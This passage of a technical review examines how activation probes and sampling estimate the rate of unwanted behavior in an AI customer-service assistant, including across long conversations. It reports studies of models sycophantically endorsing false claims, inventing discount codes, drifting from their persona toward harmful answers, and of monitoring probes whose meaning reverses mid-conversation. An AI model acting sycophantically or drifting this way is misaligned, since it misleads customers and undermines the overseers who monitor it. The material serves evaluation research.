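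The combination removes an error of nearly 12 points, but so does sampling alone, and the combination is only slightly more precise. Its 500 rollouts have an effective sample size of about 554, meaning they give the same precision as about 554 rollouts without forecasts. With λ = 1, the badly scaled forecasts make the estimate worse.

Better forecasts would hardly help. If every forecast equals the true prompt-level rate p, the variance with λ = 1 is

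Var(p)/N + E[p(1 − p)]/n

More forecasts shrink the first term, but the second comes from the random draws within each answer, which cannot be predicted from the prompt. Under the original system prompt, E[p(1 − p)] is 0.1155 and the total variance of an outcome is 0.1476. With a perfect forecast, each rollout would therefore be as informative as at most 1.28 rollouts without one. The gain is larger when most prompts have rates close to 0 or 1, because the prompt then largely determines the outcome.

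This limit explains why results from other uses of the method may not carry over. In most applications, an automatic judge makes the predictions by reading the finished answers, and people supply the true labels. Suppose 10% of answers show a behavior, and the shop's judge catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. If the judge reads 10,000 answers and people label another 500, the combined estimate is about as precise as one from 2,100 human labels alone. A judge can be this accurate because it reads the answer the model gave, whereas a prompt-time probe runs before that answer exists.

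### Using forecasts to choose which messages to sample

Forecasts can save much more when the shop uses them to decide where to sample. Nine in ten of its messages contain no false claim, so most of a random sample tells it nothing. As in importance sampling for rare behaviors, it can instead pick risky messages more often and give each result a smaller weight. If each of n draws picks message i from a pool of N with probability πᵢ, the estimate is

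r̂ = (1/n) Σᵢ yᵢ / (N πᵢ)

The variance is smallest when πᵢ is proportional to the square root of the message's rate. The table gives the standard error when the overall rate, 1.8%, is estimated from 1,000 rollouts, assuming accurate forecasts.

| How the shop picks messages | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|
| At random | 0.42 |
| At random among messages with a false claim | 0.12 |
| In proportion to the square root of the forecast | 0.10 |
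| The same, but with a fifth of the draws at random | 0.12 |

Plain random sampling would need about 16,000 rollouts to match the third row. But the second row provides most of the gain, and it requires only a text classifier that can find messages containing a false claim and the share of messages that contain one. Also using the forecasts to correct the estimate, as in prediction-powered inference, would lower the third row's standard error only from 0.104 to 0.100. *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores* (2026) also distinguishes gains due to sampling from those due to estimation.

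The design in the last row protects the shop against wrong forecasts. Suppose the probe forecasts 0 for messages without a false claim, but the assistant volunteers and endorses a wrong policy in 0.5% of them. If the shop never samples those messages, its estimate stays at 1.8% when the true rate is 2.25%. Drawing a fifth of the sample at random makes the estimate unbiased again. But because each of these unexpected cases counts five times, the standard error rises to 0.49 points, slightly worse than the 0.47 from a fully random sample.

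A simpler design is to divide the messages into groups, such as calm and angry ones, and sample and correct each group separately. *Stratified Prediction-Powered Inference for Hybrid Language Model Evaluation* (Fisch, Maynez and colleagues, 2024) found that this can give substantially narrower intervals than a single correction, especially when the predictor's accuracy differs between groups. The shop should fix the groups and sampling probabilities before it sees any results. As *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) notes, most of these methods assume that the choice of items does not depend on earlier outcomes, though newer versions allow it to.

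### Savings from choosing a model for each question

A probe can also repay its cost under fixed configurations if it makes enough forecasts. Lugoloobi and colleagues used success probes to choose which of five configurations should answer each math question: two 7-billion-parameter models and gpt-oss-20b at its low, medium and high reasoning settings. The router picks the configuration with the highest value of

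p̂ − λĉ

where p̂ is the forecast chance of success, ĉ is the configuration's average cost on a scale from 0 to 1, and λ sets how much cost matters. The table gives results on the 5,000 test questions in MATH, with five answers per question and a majority vote. The probe router's cost includes reading each question with all five configurations.

| Method | Accuracy | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b, high reasoning | 92.0% | $40.00 |
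| gpt-oss-20b, medium reasoning | 91.4% | $11.78 |
| Router using probes, λ = 0.10 | 92.1% | $12.56 |
| Router using agreement among sampled answers | 92.4% | $77.88 |

The probe router costs 69% less than always using high reasoning, in line with the reported saving of up to 70%. But always using medium reasoning, without a router, costs slightly less than the router and loses only 0.7 points of accuracy.

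The last row compares activations with sampling. The sampling router generates five answers with every configuration before choosing one, so it pays for all the generation it might have avoided. At a different setting, the probe router was more accurate and less expensive, reaching 92.8% for $20.46.

On AIME 2025, the probe router matched the best configuration's 93.3% accuracy. The reported saving is 37%, but the quoted costs ($1.15 and $1.75) give 34%. The test has only 30 questions, so either figure is uncertain. On GSM8K, one of the smaller models was as accurate as any other choice, and routing could not improve on it.

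The costs in the table leave out the training labels. Answering the 7,500 training and validation questions five times with each configuration would cost about $116 if they cost as much per question as the test set. The router saves $27 per 5,000 questions, so it would recover this after about 21,000 questions. Each configuration has its own probe, so adding a sixth configuration would require new labels.

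### Forecasting reruns from one answer

Levy and colleagues' method falls between sampling and reading only the prompt, since their forecaster needs one finished rollout to predict how often the model would repeat its answer. To build the forecaster, they fine-tune an entire copy of the target model on labels from ten runs per prompt. For 4,500 prompts, this requires 45,000 long runs and then less than a day of training on four H200 processors.

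For OLMo-3-7B-Think, the forecaster's predictions had a rank correlation of 0.571 with the observed share of matching reruns, compared with 0.305 for GPT-5.4 and 0.308 for Claude Opus 4.6 reading the same text. The forecaster used less than 1/10,000 of their estimated compute. The gap was wider for Qwen3.5-2B, where the forecaster's correlation was 0.740, compared with 0.224 for GPT-5.4 and 0.267 for Claude Opus 4.6.

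The advantage varied by dataset.

| Dataset | Forecaster | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fact checking | 0.580 | 0.537 | 0.607 |
| Logical reasoning | 0.627 | 0.245 | 0.069 |
| Math word problems | 0.140 | 0.058 | −0.043 |

Most of the overall lead comes from logical reasoning. Claude Opus 4.6, which had no training on the target model's behavior, did slightly better on fact checking.

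Forecasters again transferred poorly to new datasets. Those trained on two of the datasets and applied to the third reached correlations of only 0.242, 0.005 and 0.118, in the order of the table. Up to about 600 steps of fine-tuning on the new dataset raised these to 0.539, 0.438 and 0.193, but this required new labels. Training only a small predictor on the unmodified model's activations gave a correlation of 0.475 overall, against 0.568 for the fully fine-tuned version in the same comparison.

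The researchers compared the forecaster with other ways of reading the first answer but not with a few reruns, so we can't tell from the results how many reruns would do as well as the forecaster.

### Forecasts for many behaviors at once

The whole-answer forecasts by He and Jiralerspong need the most compute up front. By their estimate, the full project took about 1,300 GPU-hours, of which about 400 went to collecting activations and 500 to training the main predictors and testing variations. Much of the rest went to preliminary and failed runs, which someone repeating the work could avoid.

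The main training set contains two million answers, enough for 2,000 tests of 1,000 answers each. Generating that many would never be worthwhile for a company that checks one behavior in one model, but it might be for a company that checks hundreds of behaviors. That company could also have a judge reread the stored answers, though, so forecasting saves work mainly on new prompts and configurations.

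### Comparisons at equal compute

No published study appears to compare how well sampling and activation forecasts estimate the rate of an unwanted behavior under held-out system prompts, fine-tunes or steering vectors when both methods get equal compute, including the compute for labels. Wu and colleagues plotted error against compute for sampling and for their estimates from weights, but only for random networks.

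In the closest test on language models, Liu and colleagues compared their probe with running the benchmark on a random subset of questions. They calculated that, over an assumed 50 evaluations, preparing the probe was equivalent to running 2% of the questions each time. At that subset size, the probe had the smaller error overall. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, the error was 0.016 for the probe and 0.032 for the subset.

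Their own timings suggest that the subset was too small. For the base model, preparation took 8.4 hours, as long as about 11 full evaluations. If that time were spread over 50 evaluations and added to the probe's running time, it would be enough to run 28% of the questions in each evaluation. With a subset that large, the sampling error on MMLU would typically fall to about 0.009, below the probe's. The probe would have to be used for several hundred evaluations before its error on MMLU matched that of a subset that took the same total time.

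The missing experiment would be inexpensive for a small model. At the prices in the shop's example, 10,000 judged answers under each of 20 held-out system prompts would cost about $610 and give reference rates accurate to within about a percentage point.

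## Whether a forecast made at the prompt holds in a long conversation

Most of the forecasts so far concern a single answer, but a customer who disputes a return may send ten messages. A forecast made from her first message can fail later for three reasons. She may say things that the forecast didn't account for. The assistant's state may drift, so that it would answer the same message differently at turn ten than at turn one. Or the direction that the probe measures may come to represent something else, so that the same score no longer corresponds to the same behavior. The first two change how often the behavior occurs, while the third only makes the probe's estimate wrong.

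### From a rate per turn to a rate per conversation

Suppose the kitchen shop's assistant invents a discount code in 0.1% of its answers. If turns are independent, the chance of at least one invented code in 100 turns is

1 − (1 − 0.001)¹⁰⁰ = 9.5%

In practice, turns are not independent, and the table shows how much this can matter. In every row, 0.1% of answers contain an invented code and each conversation has 100 turns.

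| How invented codes are spread | Conversations with at least one |
|---|---|
| Independently | 9.5% |
| After one, a 55% chance of another in the next answer | 4.5% |
| After one, a 90% chance of another in the next answer | 1.1% |
| In every answer of one conversation in 1,000 | 0.1% |

The 55% and 90% come from *Old Habits Die Hard*, in which Simhi, Barez and colleagues (2026) measured how often a model repeats a behavior from one answer to the next. They asked three open models chains of similar questions and labeled the answers by matching text, such as phrases typical of a refusal. When the user suggested a correct answer, the models were sycophantic 55% of the time after a sycophantic answer and 23% of the time after any other answer. When the user suggested a wrong answer, which is closer to the shop's problem, the figures were 25% and 11%. The models refused about 90% of the time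 after a refusal and about 30% of the time after any other answer.

Some of this persistence arises because neighboring questions were similar, so a model that refused one would probably have refused the next anyway. Simhi and colleagues therefore gave Llama-3.1-8B the same questions after different preceding answers. The gap for refusal was only 5 to 17 percentage points, compared with almost 60 in the main test across all three models. For sycophancy toward wrong suggestions, it was 13 points, compared with 14. An earlier sycophantic answer therefore seems to make another more likely, at least in that model. Claude Opus 4.5 showed no such effect for wrong suggestions in the main test.

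The risk can also change as a conversation goes on. Let hₜ be the probability that the behavior appears at turn t, given that it has not appeared before. Statisticians call this the hazard. However the turns depend on one another, the chance of at least one occurrence in T turns is

1 − (1 − h₁)(1 − h₂) … (1 − h_T)

*Voice-Based Conversational Agents as AI Care Assistants* (2026) covers 449 sessions. In those about physical wellness, the share of assistant turns that drifted from the assistant's function, boundaries or procedure rose from 3% in the first tenth of the session to a peak of 38% between 60% and 70% of the way through. A test of opening answers would have missed most of this drift. If a model that had not yet invented a code had a 0.1% chance of doing so on each of the first 50 turns and a 0.3% chance on each of the next 50, the chance of at least one invented code would be 18%.

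Some conversations also become inconsistent sooner than others. In *Time-To-Inconsistency* (2025), which studied models under adversarial attack, the conversations with the most accumulated drift typically became inconsistent after 4.2 rounds, while low-risk conversations stayed consistent for about eight rounds or more. The shop could not use drift to sort its customers from their first messages, because drift accumulates during a conversation.

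### What the customer says later

The blender customer's first message has a prompt-level rate of 0.30. Suppose that, when the assistant corrects her, she accepts the correction half the time and otherwise sends a photograph of a sign. The assistant then gives in 40% of the time. The chance that it endorses the 60-day claim at some point is

0.30 + 0.70 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.44

The chance would be 0.58 if every such customer sent a photograph and 0.30 if none did. The activations after the first message are identical in all three cases, so even with a perfect reading of them, the forecaster must also specify how customers behave to get a rate for the whole conversation.

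Users add a lot after their first message. Tannenbaum (2026), in *The Prompt Is Not the Query*, analyzed 670 commercial conversations and 7,463 from the public PRISM collection. In conversations with at least five user messages, the first message typically contained 24.5% of the user's distinct content words in the commercial data and 18.2% in PRISM. About one follow-up message in five introduced a new kind of detail, such as a budget, a time or a correction. These figures come from word counts and keyword rules, and Tannenbaum did not test whether the additions changed the model's answers.

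Evidence of a coming failure may also appear late. In *When Evidence is Sparse* (2026), three language models read complete records of failed dialogs and agent tasks and rated how relevant each turn was to the failure. On average, the first highly relevant turn came 59% to 84% of the way through, depending on the dataset. Late evidence limits what a forecaster can learn from early text but doesn't rule out an early forecast, because the opening may already make a later mistake likely.

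### Drift along the Assistant Axis

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) measured how far Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B move from their usual helpful persona. They built the axis in much the same way as a trait direction.

1. With the help of Claude Sonnet 4, they drew up a list of 275 characters, from consultant to ghost, and five system prompts for each.
2. Each model answered 240 questions under every system prompt, which gave 1,200 answers per character. It also gave 1,200 answers in its normal persona.
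3. After dropping answers that did not really play the character, they averaged the activations for each character. They then subtracted the mean of the averages for the R fully played characters from the average for the normal persona:

v = μ(normal) − (1/R) Σᵣ μ(character r)

A high projection onto v means the model is close to its usual persona. The main direction in which the characters differed was similar to v, with a cosine similarity above 0.71 at the middle layer, so v captures much of how personas vary in these models.

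The researchers then had three other models play users in conversations of up to 15 turns. The target models stayed near their usual persona when helping with coding and writing, but moved well away from it in therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI. This pattern held for all three target models and all three simulated users.

A regression on an embedding of the latest user message alone explained 53% to 77% of the variance in the projection of the model's next answer, but only 10% of the variance in how far the projection had moved since the previous answer.

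Much of what looks like accumulated drift may therefore be a response to what the user has just said. If so, the shop's assistant might return to normal when an upset customer starts asking about blender parts. But the regression left out earlier turns, so it can't show how much they add. The latest message also depends on the conversation before it, since a customer who gets a warm reply may reveal more. The result is still a reason to take a new reading after each message rather than extrapolate from the first.

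The model's own replies can affect its later performance even when the user's messages stay the same. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) compared performance on 48 tasks with and without the model's earlier replies in the context. Keeping the replies lowered GPT-4o-mini's final success rate from 89.6% to 68.8% and Mistral-7B's from 35.4% to 6.3%. Llama-4 Scout's drop was smaller and not statistically significant. A forecast made at the first prompt can account for these replies only on average, because the model has not written them yet.

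### Earlier findings and attractor states

In 2024, Li and colleagues (a different group from Li, Shung and Stadie) had already reported drift in an older model, LLaMA-2-70B. They had it chat with itself and found significant drift within eight rounds. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (Leins, Haase and colleagues, 2026) explains that the 2024 study suggested the system prompt has less influence as the conversation grows. For the shop, both the 30-day rule and the instruction to keep customers happy would then influence the model less.

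Newer models drift too. *ContextEcho* (2026) tested 23 models from 10 organizations in long coding sessions. Some drifted almost immediately and others after tens of steps, while one stayed nearly stable in a test of up to 1,500 steps. Summarizing the history to shorten it did not reliably reset the persona. The coding conversations in the Assistant Axis study were much shorter, so their stability doesn't show that longer coding sessions stay stable.

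If long conversations settled into the same few states however they began, late behavior might be easier to forecast than the path leading to it. Ko and Geiping (2026), in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, looked for such states by having models debate 20 controversial topics for 20 turns. When a model debated a copy of itself, its last messages tended to fall in a region of text-embedding space typical of that model, and runs with different random seeds ended in similar regions. Different models' last messages still tended to fall in different regions when the researchers did not assign opposing sides.

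Ko and Geiping recount a more dramatic case from Anthropic's tests, in which copies of Claude Opus 4 talked to each other. In over 90% of conversations, they moved from discussing philosophy to thanking each other and then to exchanging symbolic messages, a pattern known as the "spiritual bliss" attractor.

One of Ko and Geiping's measures is weaker evidence of separation between models than it seems. For each model, they divide the average squared distance between its endpoints and those of the nearest other model by the spread of its own endpoints, and they interpret scores above one as separation. The score can't fall below one, even if both models end up in exactly the same region, because the average squared distance between two groups equals the sum of their spreads plus the squared distance between their centers.

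When different models debated, Claude Haiku strongly influenced its partners, while GPT-4.1 nano was easily influenced. The final state therefore depends on the partner, so these results may not apply to the shop, whose customers are people. The study also measured the position of texts in embedding space, so it doesn't show how often any unwanted behavior occurs.

### When a direction changes its meaning

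Using the Assistant Axis to track drift assumes that the axis keeps the same meaning throughout a conversation. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) show in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* that other directions can change meaning. They worked mainly with Gemma 3 27B and tested a direction meant to separate factual from non-factual answers.

They wrote yes-or-no questions with known answers, such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum. They gave the model each question with "Yes" as the answer and again with "No", and recorded the activation at the answer token. A logistic regression then learned to separate right answers from wrong ones. If φ(q, a) is its score for answer a to question q, the margin over a set of questions is

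margin = Σ [ φ(q, right answer) − φ(q, wrong answer) ]

Suppose "No" scores 3 and "Yes" scores −2 for the question about sound. The margin is 5, and it stays at 5 if both scores fall by the same amount. The margin for a single question becomes negative only if the wrong answer scores higher than the right one.

The researchers first had the user announce that it was "opposite day" and ask for the opposite of every true answer. Two example questions with false answers followed. Gemma's accuracy on general facts fell from 99.0% to 11.8%, and the margin became negative. A direction for ethical answers reversed in the same way. The regression might therefore have learned which answer the model was expected to give, which is usually the true one.

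To rule this out, Lampinen and colleagues added opposite-day versions of the questions to the training data, with the true answers still labeled as true. The new direction therefore had to identify true answers whether or not the model was supposed to give them. They then tested it during two longer conversations, one in which a model discusses its own consciousness and another in which it describes the spiritual power of chakras and eventually calls itself a god.

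The direction continued to separate true from false answers to general questions, but it reversed for questions about the subject of the conversation, so false answers scored higher than true ones. The model's behavior also changed, as measured by its accuracy.

| Questions | No conversation | After the consciousness conversation | After the chakra conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
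| The model's identity | 90.0% | 86.7% | 63.3% |
| Consciousness | 86.4% | 36.4% | not tested |
| Chakras | 77.8% | not tested | 0% |

For both conversations, the researchers replayed scripts that Gemma had not written and presented the assistant's lines as Gemma's own. When they repeated the consciousness conversation with Gemma writing its own replies, the direction reversed in a similar way. In a scripted argument between two models, the scores switched back and forth depending on which side the model was playing. Science fiction stories on related themes had much less effect.

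The researchers suggest that the model's representations follow the role it is playing. Consistent with this, the margin moved partway back when they added a final exchange to the chakra conversation in which the model criticized its earlier answers. The 12-billion-parameter Gemma also showed the reversals, but the 4-billion-parameter version changed little. The opposite-day result also appeared in Qwen3 14B, which did not answer the harder questions reliably enough for the other tests.

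The effect of steering could also reverse. Without a conversation, pushing activations along a related direction made Gemma answer "yes" more often to questions about chakras. After the chakra conversation, the same push made it answer "no" more often. The effect did not reverse in the consciousness conversation, so a successful test late in one conversation doesn't guarantee the same effect in another.

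These results come from a few unusual conversations, and the researchers didn't forecast behavior. Since Gemma's answers changed along with the direction, a probe trained to predict what Gemma would say might have held up better than one trained to detect the truth. The shop should be most careful with a probe for detecting false claims. After a customer has insisted at length on 60 days and the assistant has started to go along with her, the probe might score "Yes, 60 days" as true. Recalibrating with a single curve could not fix this if scores for other policies kept their original order.

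### Probes trained on single prompts and used on later turns

Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When Not to Answer*, tested more directly whether a probe trained on single prompts works later in a conversation. Their probes predicted whether the model had enough information to answer. The researchers created 423 conversations in which the user reveals the requirements of a task one message at a time. They labeled each conversation after every user message, counting it as underspecified until the user had given enough of the requirements. This gave 1,661 cases.

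On single prompts like those in their training data, the probes had average AUROCs between 0.94 and 0.98. The researchers then applied them to the conversations without retraining. In three of four models, the AUROC was between 0.20 and 0.55 at the middle and later layers, and a value below 0.5 means that a probe put most pairs of cases in the wrong order. In 74% to 98% of conversations across the four models, the probes signaled too early that the model had enough information, usually by one or two turns.

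The first one or two layers scored higher, between 0.77 and 0.85, but the researchers could identify those layers only after seeing the results on conversations. For one model, Granite, removing its earlier replies from the context raised the best score from 0.789 to 0.829. Those replies therefore seem to be part of what the single-prompt probe handled poorly.

Training new probes on cases from all turns solved the problem. With whole conversations held out for testing, they scored between 0.925 and 0.935, but a classifier given only the words in the user's messages scored 0.91. Some of this accuracy comes from the turn number, because later turns are more likely to contain enough information. Among cases at the same turn, the new probes averaged 0.79 to 0.81 and the text classifier scored 0.79. Training on later turns is clearly necessary, but in this test the activations added almost nothing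 beyond the text.

### Direct tests of later behavior

Lampinen and colleagues tested probes for truth, and Kamiński and colleagues tested probes for missing information. Neither group tested forecasts of behavior, so we can only infer that those would fail in the same way. Two other experiments compare an early reading of a model's internal states with what the model did later.

In the first, Lu and colleagues used a reading from one turn to predict behavior in the next. They combined 275 character prompts with 10 harmless questions to create 2,750 opening turns. They projected each opening answer onto the Assistant Axis, then paired each opening with each of 440 harmful requests as the second turn. The absolute correlation between the projection and the rate of harmful answers was 0.39 to 0.52, so the projection explained 15% to 27% of the variance. Models close to their usual persona rarely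 gave harmful answers.

Distance from that persona doesn't fully predict how harmful the answers will be, since "angel" and "demon" were about equally far from it but the demon gave more harmful answers. A person could have guessed that difference from the characters' names, and the researchers did not report a comparison with a text classifier. The test also covered only the next turn and used a reading from a finished answer, so it doesn't show how well a reading at the first prompt would work.

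In the second experiment, from *Doomed from the Start*, Ruan, Huang and colleagues (2026) forecast whether agents would fail at tasks lasting up to 20 rounds. They tested three small models in TextCraft, a crafting game, and WebShop, a simulated online store, with 800 attempts for each pairing of model and environment. After each of the first six rounds, a separate linear probe read the activation at the end of the agent's latest action.

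The AUROC of early forecasts varied a lot. For Qwen-2.5-7B in TextCraft, it was already 0.86 after one round. For Qwen3-1.7B in WebShop, it rose from 0.59 after one round to 0.90 after three. For Llama-3.2-3B in WebShop, it stayed near chance until after the second round. An early forecast can therefore be good or nearly useless, so the shop would have to test its own assistant to find out which.

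The probes did better than a predictor based on visible behavior, such as answer length, error messages and token probabilities. But that predictor did not use the task description, so some of the probes' first-round accuracy may reflect how hard the task looked. Scores for successive rounds also cover different sets of attempts, because over a third of attempts ended within two rounds. The probes predicted task failure, which may be easier to forecast than sycophancy toward a customer whose messages are not yet known.

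### Taking a new reading at every turn

The shop could set up its forecasts for conversations as follows.

1. Choose a horizon and a population. For example, forecast whether the assistant will endorse a false claim within ten answers, for customers like those who disputed returns last month.
2. Collect conversations cut off at many different turns. From each point, sample several next answers under the new configuration and judge them. To measure the hazard, use only points before the first endorsement.
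3. Train the probe on points from all turns, with each conversation entirely in the training set or entirely in the test set. Compare it with predictors that see only the text or the turn number.
4. Read the activations again after every customer message, before the assistant answers.
5. Sample some complete conversations and compare forecasts with outcomes separately for early, middle and late turns. Recalibrate if necessary.

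*Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026) describes a suitable model for the hazard, although its predictors are experimental conditions. With activations, the model would be

log( hₜ / (1 − hₜ) ) = αₜ + w · aₜ

where aₜ is the activation at turn t, and αₜ lets the baseline risk differ from turn to turn. This forecasts the next answer. The shop can't multiply such forecasts to cover the rest of the conversation, because it doesn't yet have the later activations. It would need a second probe, trained on whether the behavior appeared at any point before the horizon.

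When customers leave early, the usual survival formula can overstate how many conversations will contain an endorsement. Suppose the assistant endorses a false claim in its first answer in 10 of 100 conversations. Of the other 90 customers, 60 leave and 30 write again, and the assistant endorses the claim for 6 of those 30. The hazards are 10% and 20%, so the formula gives 1 − 0.9 × 0.8 = 28%, but only 16 of the 100 conversations contain an endorsement. The 28% estimates what would happen if everyone stayed for two turns, assuming the assistant would have been as likely to endorse the claim for those who left as for those who stayed. To predict how many endorsements it will see, the shop should count a departure as the end of the conversation.

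A probe's accuracy at one turn may not hold at another. In *How Do LLMs Persuade?*, Jaipersaud, Krueger and Lubana (2025) applied a probe after every turn to detect whether one speaker had persuaded the other. The probe was most accurate near the middle of conversations between people but near the end of conversations written by language models. In one case, its persuasion score rose when a person who had refused to donate said a friendly goodbye. The study shows why accuracy averaged over all turns can mislead, though it doesn't test forecasts, because the probe detects persuasion in the text so far.

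False alarms also accumulate over repeated readings. If a monitor wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless turns, independently of one another, it will flag 9.5% of harmless 100-turn conversations. Ruan and colleagues therefore chose their thresholds by the share of successful attempts that passed all six checks. They also note that, by the rule of three, a monitor must let through about 299 new successful attempts without stopping any to show that it lets through at least 99% of them in general.

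### Simulated users and the cost of long rollouts

Sampling whole conversations avoids the problem of changing activations, but it needs customer messages. A reply replayed from an old conversation, such as "yes" or "that one", may make no sense if the assistant asks a different question this time. *Designing Reliable LLM-as-a-Judge Measurement Systems for Multi-Turn Business Agents* (2026) points out this problem and proposes having a language model play the user, after checking that it does so realistically.

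Simulated users should be checked against real people because they can make an agent look better or worse than it is. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 people and found that simulated users were too cooperative and showed too little frustration, which raised agents' success rates. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) found that in retail tasks, simulated users made agents look worse than they were on hard tasks and better than they were on moderately difficult ones. The simulations were also less accurate for some groups, especially speakers of African American English and Indian English.

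*Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (Huang, 2026) takes real conversations in which the assistant challenged or endorsed something the user said, and compares the user's real reply with a simulated one. How users react at these points matters a lot to the shop. When the assistant wrongly endorsed the user's position, 12% of real users who replied pushed back, compared with 58% of the replies from one GPT-based simulator. When the assistant correctly challenged the user, the rates were 19% for real users and 21% for the simulator.

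With that simulator, the shop's imaginary customers would often object after the assistant wrongly agreed to 60 days, giving the assistant chances to correct itself that it rarely gets from real customers. Three other simulators reacted to challenges and endorsements much more like real users, so the shop should check its chosen simulator against its own past conversations.

A simulated customer can also drift. Leins and colleagues had four models play students with ADHD in 1,200 conversations of 28 turns and found that the symptoms they expressed became less consistent with their instructions. Repeating the full character description reduced the drift rate by 35% to 38%, and instructions tailored to the symptoms that had drifted reduced it by 87%. If a simulated angry customer gradually becomes polite, the assistant's sycophancy may fall because the customer changed.

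Fixed scripts can miss failures that appear only when the user adapts to the model's replies. *Eliciting Behaviors in Multi-Turn Conversations* (2025) tested messages that adapted in this way and found failures in an average of 45%, 19% and 77% of attempts on three tasks, using a few thousand queries per task. Existing fixed conversations produced few or no failures. An adaptive search shows that a failure is possible, but it doesn't estimate how often ordinary customers would cause it.

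Long rollouts also cost far more than single answers. Suppose each exchange adds 400 tokens, and both the judge and the simulated customer reread the conversation at every turn. At the prices used for the shop's earlier tests, with the simulated customer priced like the judge, a 20-turn conversation costs about 19 cents, roughly 60 times as much as one judged answer. A test with 1,000 such conversations would cost about $185. The shop could pay for that once, but repeating it for dozens of system prompts, or with people playing the customers, would be much harder to afford.

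A less expensive option is to cut real conversations off at random turns and sample only the next answer, much as Williams and colleagues did. The customer's messages are real, but the assistant's earlier replies come from the old configuration. If the new system prompt would have led the assistant to agree at turn two, a test that starts from the old assistant's refusal can't show what would have happened next. The shop could estimate this error by running a smaller number of complete conversations under the new prompt, with staff playing some of the customers.
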